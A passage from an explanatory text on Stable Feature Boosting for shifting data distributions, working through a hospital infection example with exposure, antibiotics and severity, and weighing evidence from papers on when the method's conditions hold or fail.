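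Stable Feature Boosting is designed for classification, but the same idea works in the infection example, which meets all three conditions. Since X2 = aY + h and Y = X1 + e, the slope of antibiotics on exposure is a. At a new hospital, an analyst can therefore estimate a without knowing anyone's severity, and then use the best rule there, (X1 + aX2)/(1 + a²). If a = −1, this rule has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for exposure alone and 3.5 for the old rule.

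The evidence from real data is less clear. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports gains on synthetic and real data, including cases where the conditions may not hold. But Reddy and colleagues point out that ordinary training remained competitive on a medical data set not built for this problem.

The independence condition is also easy to violate. Suppose a new hospital ignores severity and gives antibiotics as a precaution to patients with high exposure, so that X2 = X1 + h. The slope of X2 on X1 is 1, as it would be if a were 1. An analyst who relied on this slope would predict with (X1 + X2)/2 and get an error of 1.25, compared with 1 from exposure alone.
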